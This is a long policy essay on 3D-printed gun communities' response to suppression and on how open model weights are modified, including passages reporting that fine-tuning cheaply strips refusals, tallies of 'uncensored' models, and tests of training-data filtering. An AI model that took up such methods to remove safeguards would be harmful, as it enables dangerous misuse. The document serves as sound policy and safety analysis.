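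This is the best evidence that an attempt at suppression prompted a design, because the designer said so himself. It is still unclear how much the ban caused, since Ivan may already have been planning a magazine and picked the name out of spite. A magazine is also an accessory, and this one did not make any gun more reliable. It did give people something new in places like California, which prohibits magazines holding more than ten rounds. Work on it also continued, since the California Attorney General found a second version in The Gatalog's catalogue in 2026.

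Deterrence Dispensed responded to bans by moving its conversations to other platforms. It set up on Tumblr in 2019 and was at one point the sixth most popular team on Keybase, an encrypted chat service. Zoom then bought Keybase, and by early 2021 the service was banning groups that shared printable gun files.

The FGC-9 Mk II came out in April 2021, only a few months after the ban. Most of the work was probably done before the group lost its chat rooms, since a revised gun with a 194-page manual can't have been produced in a few weeks. The release shows that the members could finish a project after the ban, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily they could start one.

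The group moved to a chat server, where the Urutau's designer later recruited testers. It may have lost old discussions, test reports and members in the move, but nobody has published a count.

Companies have also enforced their bans unevenly. Basra found that YouTube had left up videos with instructions for making FGC-9 parts while removing other printed-gun videos that did not appear to contain any. Such enforcement could easily frustrate hobbyists who only want to discuss guns and miss the material the rule was written for.

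### The loss of a designer and an administrator, 2021 and 2024

Design work suddenly lost its most famous contributor when Duygu died in the summer of 2021. His death followed a police raid but was not an act of suppression.

Other people kept modifying Duygu's gun, and the Urutau appeared three years later. But ZC had begun active work on the Urutau before Duygu died, so it wasn't a response to his death. No one can know what Duygu would have designed next, so a catalogue of published files can't show which designs were lost when he died.

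In November 2024, New York State Police announced the arrest of Peter Celentano, an administrator of Deterrence Dispensed, in a case involving more than a hundred printed weapons. He eventually faced over 1,000 gun-related charges. He may be the man whom federal agents had arrested in October, according to Defense Distributed, though the dates and agencies don't quite match. The outcome of the prosecution is unclear. The police announcement was about weapons, so the case was not, on its face, an attempt to stop anyone from publishing files.

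The group's catalogue kept growing, from more than 200 files in June 2024 to more than 240 in January 2026, and an analyst for the California Attorney General found new designs there in March 2025. The group added about two files a month after June 2024, compared with about three a month before then if the first 200 built up steadily from February 2019.

The numbers suggest a slowdown but are too rough to establish one. Both totals are minimums. The group may have uploaded many old designs at once when it set up the profiles, which would make its earlier pace look faster than it was. Some of the new files may also have appeared between June and the arrest. The growth rules out little beyond a complete halt.

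The killing of Brian Thompson in December 2024 and the Supreme Court's ruling on gun kits in March 2025 also drew attention to printed guns in the same period. The California Attorney General argues that the ruling made printed guns more appealing to people who would otherwise have bought a kit. If so, restricting kits increased demand for printed-gun files while the group was coping with an arrest.

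### California's suit against The Gatalog

California's lawsuit is the most direct attack so far on people who publish tested designs. The San Francisco City Attorney (2026) announced it with the state's attorney general on 6 February 2026. The defendants are the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPEW LLC and the foundation's three officers, Holladay, Larosiere and Elik.

California relies on two laws. One, in force since 2023, prohibits distributing printable gun files to anyone without a licence to manufacture guns. The other, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits knowingly, willfully or recklessly promoting or facilitating unlicensed gunmaking. Each violation of either law can bring a penalty of up to $25,000. According to CTRLPEW LLC, the distribution law now also presumes that a website's owner or manager is responsible, though the defendant can try to rebut this. That presumption is useful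 against a group whose contributors mostly hide their names, because the state can start with whoever runs the site.

To show that the files work, investigators downloaded one design in San Francisco, printed the frame and completed a functioning pistol with parts that anyone can buy. No court has yet ruled on whether the defendants broke the law.

CTRLPEW LLC sued California's attorney general five days after the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported the company's claim that the state was unlawfully discouraging protected speech. The company and its fellow plaintiffs filed a revised complaint in the Florida federal court on 1 May. They ask the court to forbid California from applying its laws to what they write and publish in Florida, but not to stop the California case or protect distribution in California.

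The plaintiffs argue in part that a design file only describes a shape, and they point out that California's own filings distinguish it from the instructions a printer follows. The California Attorney General reasonably answers that most of the downloads also include directions for printing the design. The plaintiffs reply that written directions are speech too, so their position doesn't really depend on the claim that a file only describes a shape.

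They also object that they put many of the works online years before the relevant laws took effect, and that they can't reliably tell which visitors are in California. This is a strong point about copies that strangers already hold, since Holladay cannot get those back, but a weaker one about the links on his own website, which he can take down.

California has asked a state court for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to CTRLPEW LLC, the state wants the order to bind people acting together with the defendants, and has said it may need to enforce it through internet providers and social-media platforms. The Gatalog's downloads are all on one outside platform, so such an order could make them much harder to find even if it removed no copies from people's computers. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

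Some design work had already stopped by May. Holladay said he was holding back the stronger rifle part and other designs that he had finished or nearly finished. A licensed gun manufacturer in Florida that had joined the suit said that it had used CTRLPEW's website to find and evaluate new models, and that it no longer had any new ones to look at.

This is unusually specific evidence that suppression interrupted an improvement, with a named designer, a part meant to fix a known weakness and a stated reason for not publishing it. However, the plaintiffs need to prove harm, and the interruption may be temporary, since Holladay says he would resume immediately if the court protected him. Other people designed about four fifths of The Gatalog's catalogue, and there is no clear public sign of whether they have slowed down, moved elsewhere or begun sharing privately.

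| Episode | Target | Design work afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown, 2013 | Defense Distributed's website | Others altered the Liberator within days; a semi-automatic design appeared by September; the Shuty line began in 2015 | Heavy publicity; cheaper printers |
| Court orders and outages, 2018 | DEFCAD and the federal policy it relied on | A new group formed and announced the FGC-9 in March 2019 | Wilson's arrest on an unrelated charge |
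| Twitter ban, 2019 | Ivan the Troll's account | He released a magazine named after Menendez, and then a larger one | The group was new and growing quickly |
| Keybase ban, 2021 | Deterrence Dispensed's chat rooms | The FGC-9 Mk II appeared in April, probably after long preparation | The Urutau project was getting under way |
| Duygu's death, 2021 | Not suppression, though it followed a police raid | Others modified the FGC-9; the Urutau appeared in 2024 | Supporters treated him as a martyr |
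| Celentano's arrest, 2024 | An administrator, over weapons | The catalogue grew, perhaps more slowly | The Thompson killing; the Supreme Court's ruling on kits |
| California's suit, 2026 | The Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPEW LLC and three officers | Holladay stopped publishing and withheld finished work; the effect on others is unclear | New laws on printers; a federal ruling on unfinished gun parts |

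### The turn toward printers and suppliers

Officials have also begun to act against the equipment and materials used to turn a file into a gun. The main aim is to reduce the number of guns people make, but the measures could also affect designers, who need printers too.

An early target was Coast Runner, a company founded by Cody Wilson that sells computer-controlled milling machines, which cut parts from solid material. In the San Diego case against it, Courthouse News reported, the company's lawyer called the products "general machines" that can just as well make screws. The other side argued that Wilson marketed them to Californians because he disliked the state's gun laws. A judge barred their sale to people in California.

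In October 2026 San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes filament, the plastic that 3D printers melt and lay down in layers. Edwards (2026), in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*, and Sharp (2026), in *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*, correctly identify the county as the plaintiff, but the Tom's Hardware headline, *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker*, names the state.

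The county, working with the Giffords Law Center, alleges that Polymaker made a "strategic business choice" to sell filament to Californians for making illegal guns. According to Tom's Hardware, the county's theory is that this marketing turns a harmless plastic into a regulated "firearm precursor part". The county also cites spools that police found in the workshop of a 16-year-old they suspected of planning a school shooting. Sharp got no response from the company.

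The spools show that someone used the plastic, but the county's case depends much more on what Polymaker told its customers. Filament has many other uses. A win for the county might lead suppliers to avoid gun enthusiasts, but the same plastic would probably stay on sale to everyone, including designers.

New York has gone further and regulated the printers. Its 2026 budget bill proposed that every 3D printer in the state check each job with a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" and refuse to print anything the software flagged as a gun or gun part. By August the state had passed a printer law. Amir reported in June that California was considering a similar requirement for new printers (*California moves to ban the sale of 3D printers*, 2026). The California bill was still pending in late August, and its status since then is unclear.

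People in the printing industry doubt that the software can work. In *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, Stevenson (2026) concedes that a program could recognize particular shapes but calls reliable blocking "basically impossible". The software has to infer an object's purpose from its shape, and many harmless brackets, tubes and housings resemble gun parts. Adjusting the filter to block fewer harmless jobs would make it miss more guns.

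Stevenson writes for a trade that would bear the cost of these laws, though the technical objection doesn't depend on that. The objection does set a very high standard for a filter. One that recognized only the best-known guns might still discourage a beginner who has downloaded one of them, though it would have less effect on an experienced designer working on a new part. So if blocking works at all, it is more likely to reduce the number of people who make guns than to stop designs from improving.

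### Did suppression leave improvement "untouched"?

No attempt at suppression stopped design work across the movement, and designers published a better gun or a better manual after most of the attempts that are old enough to judge. The dates do not support the strongest version of the case against suppression, which is that it left improvement "untouched".

"Untouched" is also inaccurate for several designs. Suppression made some less capable, led to others being withdrawn or delayed, and probably provoked at least one. The Urutau lost its automatic fire partly because the manual's writer was worried about export rules. The Gatalog and DEFCAD removed designs to settle Everytown's lawsuit, though those disputes were over a name and a logo. Holladay has kept a finished part to himself since California sued him. Ivan named a magazine after the senator who wanted him banned.

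The overall effect of suppression on the pace of improvement is unknown. Comparing the periods before and after each episode can't reveal it, because printers and plastics improved throughout. Guns would have improved after almost any date since 2013, whether or not a government had acted.

Projects can also take years, which makes the effects of suppression hard to see. ZC had the idea for the Urutau in 2019 and released it in 2024. If the Keybase ban in 2021 discouraged someone from starting a similar project, a gun that would have been released in 2026 might never appear, and no one would think to connect its absence with a ban from a chat service. Designers who quit after reading about Duygu's raid would be just as hard to find, because people who give up leave little work for researchers to catalogue.

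Authorities tend to act against groups that are already doing well. Menendez went after Ivan because he had become influential, and California sued a group with more than 150 designs. Progress afterwards may therefore just continue an existing trend, and it might have been faster without the intervention. The publicity from a ban or lawsuit can also attract recruits even as the action frightens off existing members. These two effects could offset each other and leave the rate of releases unchanged.

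California's suit offers a better comparison than the earlier episodes because it targeted three officers from a much larger group of contributors. If those three published fewer new designs after February 2026 while comparable designers kept their usual pace, that would be fairly good evidence that the suit slowed them down. If other designers took over the abandoned projects, that would be evidence that the work had moved to them. Researchers would need to know when each project began, finished testing and was released. They would also have to account for other designers publishing less because they expected to be sued next.

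### The American shelter

All of these attempts happened while much of the United States allowed people to design, build and test guns at home. That may be a better explanation for why design work continued than anonymity or the number of copies. Files can survive almost any takedown, but developing a new gun also requires someone to fire it and report what breaks.

The Urutau depended heavily on this, because ZC relied mostly on American testers. The Gatalog's officers also live in the United States, and its leaders approve designs only after testing. If federal law had prohibited homemade guns, the group could still have kept old files online, but testing new ones would have carried much more legal risk for everyone involved.

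Duygu is the main counterexample. He worked on the FGC-9 in Germany despite the risk of prison, so legal shelter isn't strictly necessary. But he had a good deal of help from people who faced less risk. Basra credits Ivan, an American, with groundbreaking work on the gun's barrel, and FOSSCAD and Derwood had already solved some of the other problems.

Legal protection for making guns at home has always been incomplete. Federal export rules applied to the Liberator's files even though Americans could lawfully make the gun, and New York arrested Celentano under its own laws. California makes it a crime to print a gun without a license. Courts elsewhere have strengthened the protection. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide* (2026), the Texas ruling of August 2026 on unfinished guns covers "current or future members" of the Second Amendment Foundation, the gun-rights group in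 the case, so someone who joins now could also be protected.

That ruling is about physical gun parts and gives no general right to publish files. It also leaves state gun laws in force, according to All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*, although opponents of New York's printer law may use its reasoning about vague limits. The Florida suit matters more to the design groups. If California can penalize a Floridian for publishing from Florida, designers in permissive states will have to consider the laws of the strictest state their files can reach. If it can't, Holladay says he will release the rifle part, though California can still pursue people who print guns inside its borders.

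## How communities modify released model weights

Unlike the gun files in the Florida case, most open weights come from companies that chose to publish them. Researchers, small firms and hobbyists then change the models and publish their own versions, usually through the same few hubs.

### What the weights are

A language model turns text into numbers and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, so an untrained model produces nonsense. During training, the software predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of pieces, called tokens, each roughly as long as a short word. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned about grammar, facts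 and programming. Image generators train on pictures in a different way, but their weights serve the same purpose.

Once a model's weights are online, the developer can't see what people do with the model or cut off their access. People learn little about the model by reading the weights, because no single number represents a fact or a behavior. Those who modify a model have to test it to find out what their changes did.

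Developers usually give a model's size as its number of weights, also called parameters. Many models that people run at home have about 8 billion. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

### Four ways to change a model

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical questions. The model already has grammar and general knowledge, so the new examples only need to adjust it.

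An *adapter* is a small add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged. Suppose one table of weights in a model has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. An adapter can describe a change to the whole table with two narrow tables of 4,000 by 16, which are multiplied together when the model runs. Together, the narrow tables hold 128,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, and the resulting file is easy to share, though its users still need the base model.

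*Merging* combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It requires no training. The merged model may have some of the strengths of each original, but whoever made it has to test it to be sure.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model may be slightly less accurate, but it fits on many more home computers.

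Fine-tuning a model can take far less computing than training it. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of safeguards for open weights, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Fine-tuning them later on 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two specialized processors. The original training used about 1,800 times as much text and, at the fine-tuning speed, would have taken the same two processors around three and a half years.

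The real difference in cost may be smaller, because large training runs tend to use their processors more efficiently. But a company making a base model also pays for data collection and failed experiments. The models were also small, and the researchers didn't intend them to compete with the best of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and very few organizations could afford to train a model like it.

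Adapters can take even less work to train. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites creators who said they had trained an image adapter on as few as 20 pictures, and a video tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes. People who make tutorials have reason to make the work sound easy, but the thousands of adapters online suggest that it isn't very hard.

### Why safety training doesn't last

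Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. Someone with the weights can train it further, which can weaken or remove the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. They also report that most attempts to make safety training resist tampering fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

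*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety protections from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also sometimes weaken its refusals by accident, so a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may need to test the model's safety again.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most modified language models are on Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest public hub for AI models. It had more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, when *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Two years later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the hub.

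People who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to build family trees. In one tree, an IBM model has 146 descendants, of which 18 derive directly from the original and 13 of those are only compressed copies. The other 128 all descend from two of the 18, both fine-tuned models, and the tree runs to five generations. Most derivatives in this family have no descendants, while a few are the basis for many later models.

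Licences tend to become more permissive when models are fine-tuned. Among about 320,000 pairs of a model and its fine-tuned version, 15 per cent had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. The licences that most often replace it contain neither condition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. Some uploaders may also pick a familiar licence without reading the original.

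Documentation also gets worse as models are modified. A parent model's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have descriptions labelled as software-generated. Someone using a model several generations down a family tree may know very little about what went into it.

The study compares the models' labels and descriptions, not their behaviour. It found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Laufer and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning pushes models in similar directions. The resemblance could partly come from the automatic descriptions, which would make unrelated changes look alike. The family trees also don't show how many of the derivatives are better than their parents at anything.

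### Models without refusals

Sokhansanj looked for repositories of modified language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025, Hugging Face had 8,608 of them, out of more than 2 million repositories. They had 43 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38 million for a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

These numbers are approximate and could be too high or too low. The search terms included "roleplay", which would also match models for writing fiction, and the search would miss an uncensored model whose description used none of the terms. More than half of the repositories use a file format designed for home computers, so many are probably repackaged copies of the same modified model. Download counts may also overstate the number of users, because one person may download a model several times.

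A few accounts dominate the supply. The repositories belong to 1,303 accounts, but the largest account hosts 18.5 per cent of the repositories, and the top 20 account for 86 per cent of downloads. The paper's abstract attributes just over 60 per cent of downloads to the top 5 per cent of accounts, but this must be an error, as the main text gives that figure for the top five accounts. Most of the largest providers seem to be individuals or small teams who convert and host models in bulk. If they stopped, the supply would shrink for a while, though other people could do the same conversions.

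Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

An AI model graded the answers, and it agreed almost perfectly with Sokhansanj's judgement on a sample of 300. But the test counted partial compliance as compliance and did not measure whether an answer would help anyone do harm. A small model may answer a dangerous question incorrectly. The result is therefore good evidence that the models had stopped refusing, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous they were.

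New base models seem to drive this activity. Uploads of uncensored models rose after major releases and then slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. The share based on Alibaba's Qwen models also rose, from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards, while the share based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent. Sokhansanj suspects that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, but modifiers may also have preferred the newer Qwen models for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

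### Models of real people

Image models have their own hub, Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", a tag creators use for models that generate pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 80 per cent of the models were adapters. The researchers also looked more closely at about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found that 96 per cent depicted women, and saw no sign that any of them had consented. Not all were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

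Again, a few creators were very active and many contributed only occasionally. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Tips from other users totaled roughly $1,500, so money was probably not the main motive for most uploaders.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model that was cheap to adapt. By December people were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise, but 44 per cent of the Flux adapters added to Civitai that December depicted real people. As with the uncensored language models, hobbyists could do much more once a company had released a better model to modify.

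### Three models that got away from their publishers

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. Meta had copies taken down from several sites, but other copies kept circulating.

Within weeks of the leak of Meta's model weights, a programmer published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University also fine-tuned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Meta was already giving the weights to academics, so Alpaca could easily have appeared without the leak, although accounts of the leak often treat both projects as its results. The leak mattered more to hobbyists who would not have qualified for access.

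The leak gave hobbyists a head start of only a few months, because Meta openly released a successor, Llama 2, that July. Most of what they have built since is based on models that Meta meant to publish. Llama models account for about half of the uncensored repositories in Sokhansanj's data, and the early growth in uploads followed Llama 2's release.

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a set of language models fine-tuned from models by the French company Mistral. The team withdrew them about a day later, saying it had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. Users who already had the files put them back online, and commercial services later offered the largest version. The licence allowed this. The team hadn't run the test, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the models were unusually harmful. But if the test had found something serious, Microsoft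 could have done little about the copies.

Runway, an American company that makes AI video tools, published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the files from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them to a copy. Some months later, Hawkins and colleagues found that the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Many of those downloads were probably automatic, but the model was plainly still in use.

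In all three cases other people kept the weights available, and the publisher lost little more than control of the official page. A withdrawal might have more effect on a less popular model, because few people may have saved a copy and its disappearance may go unnoticed.

### Civitai bans models of real people

In 2025 Civitai, a hub rather than a publisher, came under pressure. It had banned suggestive pictures of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues noticed that its rules did not clearly forbid models that could make them. Uploaders only had to make sure the sample images were not suggestive.

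Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 and paused card payments from the 23rd, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships. Civitai also banned all models designed to depict real people, citing its payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

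404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, but Hawkins and colleagues had found that the company seemed to act mainly on complaints.

This migration was substantial but far from complete. If the reuploaded models are the same kind that Hawkins and colleagues counted, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have moved to private groups, and many people must have kept the files they had downloaded. Hugging Face was also less convenient to search because it had no equivalent of Civitai's "Celebrity" tag.

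Tensor.Art, a similar site, also came under pressure from payment processors and "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to host their work. The ban probably made these models harder for casual users to find. It is unclear whether it led people to make fewer deepfakes, since anyone with a base model and some photographs could still train an adapter at home.

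### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

If users can undo safety training and nobody can recall the weights, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach with biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of all documents. For the last stage of training, they used a less strict version that passed the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training.

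The researchers used multiple-choice questions from an existing test to measure what the models had learned. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the models never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

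The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with the best existing safeguards, which other studies had generally tested against far less training. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the leading alternative safeguards.

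This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive fine-tuning, but a filtered model could still use the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find information it had never learned, though its user could presumably search for the same thing. No safeguard they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this didn't clearly help and often raised the scores of filtered models.

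The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded group could do much more of it. The study shows that filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but not how much work it would take someone who kept trying. The models were small, and the questions tested facts related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

### Moonshot's filtered release

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

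Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Moonshot built its new model on the existing K3 base and removed the material only from later stages of training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The base had already learned from whatever was in its original data.

Moonshot also trained a version without the removals and compared the two on its own test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

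| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model failed twice as often as the unfiltered version but was still far better at hacking than K3. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It did keep the released model below DeepSeek's, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. By Moonshot's own measure, the release therefore did not give the public a more capable hacking model than it already had. This is much less than making the model safe, which Moonshot didn't claim to have done.

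It is unclear whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. O'Brien and colleagues' results give little reason to expect Moonshot's removals to hold up as well. O'Brien and colleagues kept a body of facts out of their models from the start, while Moonshot began with a finished base model and kept the general coding skills that hacking depends on. Someone trying to restore the missing performance would also start with a model that solves four tasks in five.

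The model's size may be a bigger obstacle for hobbyists. Even at 4 bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Fine-tuning needs even more, so a hobbyist would probably have to rent a cluster of specialized processors.

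## The argument from printed guns to open model weights

Moonshot filtered its model while it still controlled the weights. Control is hard to regain after a release, and the history of printed guns suggests an argument against even trying:

1. Nobody can recall a published file.
2. A dispersed community can improve the file without its first publisher.
3. So suppressing that publisher does not reduce what people can eventually do.
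4. Open weights are like printable gun files in the relevant ways.
5. So restricting one publisher of weights achieves little.

Step 3 depends on steps 1 and 2, and step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4. Most of the argument's problems come from the word "eventually" in step 3 and the comparison in step 4.

### Who makes the comparison

Hardly anyone has set out this argument in print. Writers on open weights more often compare them with open-source software, though *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that the benefits of sharing software would not transfer straightforwardly to advanced AI. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also look beyond the software analogy, and treat an AI system's computing power, data, source code and weights separately. According to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, researchers relied on ideas from computer security in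 2019, when they debated OpenAI's decision to hold back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2.

Arguments about open AI do mention guns, but seldom printable gun files. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) compares articles about AI technology to a do-it-yourself manual for machine guns and argues for restricting access to both. The paper assumes that a programmer with a detailed enough article could write an AI system. That assumption doesn't fit today's large models, which also take enormous computing power to train.

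Gun-rights supporters have made a broader comparison. *OSD 384*, a July 2026 newsletter from Open Source Defense, argues that Americans should think about AI through the Second Amendment, which it says "embraces the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralized". The newsletter is about gun rights in general, and it complains mainly about government control of closed models. One reader came closer to the argument from printed guns, commenting that encryption supporters had prevailed in the 1990s "by being impossible to stop more than any legal argument" and that avoiding AI regulation would require the same.

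In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that supporters of open weights have adapted an old gun slogan: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, rejects a similar slogan in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He was responding to a view described by Politico, that the best way to stop a bad guy with a dangerous model is to give good guys the same model. Mowshowitz writes that "the parallel with guns does not work the way you would like it to", because if both sides get a hacking model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their software. He thinks defenders need a better model and earlier access.

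### Copies that nobody can recall

After a judge ordered Cody Wilson's gun files offline in 2018, he said in WNYC Studios' *The Battle Over 3-D Guns*, "You cannot take them back." Within days of the order, Meyer (2018) reported in *Those Banned 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Now Available on Another Site* that activists were distributing the files elsewhere. A report from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, similarly says that developers who publish model weights can't withdraw access to them.

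A company can shut off access to a closed model after releasing it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its models, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Open Source Defense says access to one of them, Fable, came back after 20 days. A company that had already published its weights could not have obeyed such an order.

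The objection to step 1 is that a surviving copy is of little use to people who can't find it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can work with the sites that distribute its weights to stop further access there, though existing copies stay in circulation. Fewer people will also keep a spare copy of the largest open models, which are far too big for an old memory stick that could hold a gun file. The reply is that someone has always hosted popular models, as happened with WizardLM-2 after it was withdrawn. Step 1 is true of copies in general, but it doesn't guarantee that they remain easy to get.

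### Improvement without the first publisher

The gun case supports step 2 well. As Reason points out, the movement outlasted the downfall of its founder, Wilson, and a defeat at the Supreme Court, and its guns are now much better and easier to make. The designers did, however, rely on places where volunteers could lawfully test guns.

The open-weights community can change the models it downloads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of "capability overhang", where improvements after release make a system much more capable than it seemed in its initial safety tests. Alexander is more doubtful about how far this can go, saying that people who hold a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it". That is too strong if taken literally, since a fine-tuned model can beat its parent at particular tasks. His point is that downloading a leading model doesn't turn the user into a leading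 AI company.

One reason is that published weights are the result of training and leave out much of what went into it, so in this respect they are more like a finished gun than its design. A Lawfare article on Meta's Llama 3.2 explains that users can adjust the published weights but can't retrain the underlying model to produce new ones without the training data. A gun designer who opens someone else's CAD file, by contrast, can redraw any part of the design.

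### Stopping, delaying and deterring

According to step 3, suppression does not reduce what people can "eventually" do. Even if a takedown doesn't stop anyone with enough patience, it could still delay people who have to look for another copy, or deter people who decide the search isn't worth the trouble.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people a year would use a certain design if it were easy to find. Of these, 900 are casual users, ten of whom would commit a crime with it, and 100 are determined users, 20 of whom would do so. A court then closes the main site, and finding a working copy takes a week. Nine in ten casual users give up, including nine of the ten who would have committed a crime, but all the determined users carry on.

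The number of users falls by 81 per cent, from 1,000 to 190, and the number of criminals falls by 30 per cent, from 30 to 21. The best gun anyone can make is just as good as before. Step 3 is true in this example, because everyone could still get the design eventually, but the court order has achieved a good deal.

A defender of the argument can reply that the most dangerous people are also the most determined. If all 30 criminals had been in the determined group, the order would have prevented no crimes and inconvenienced 810 harmless hobbyists. The real proportions are unknown for both guns and AI models, so the example can't be used to judge how useful suppression is. It still shows that step 5 doesn't follow from the survival of the files alone.

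Some people give up when a task is difficult. A 2018 commentary in Fortune described "a significant knowledge and craftsmanship barrier" to making a gun at home and predicted that not everyone would try. Better manuals have since lowered that barrier.

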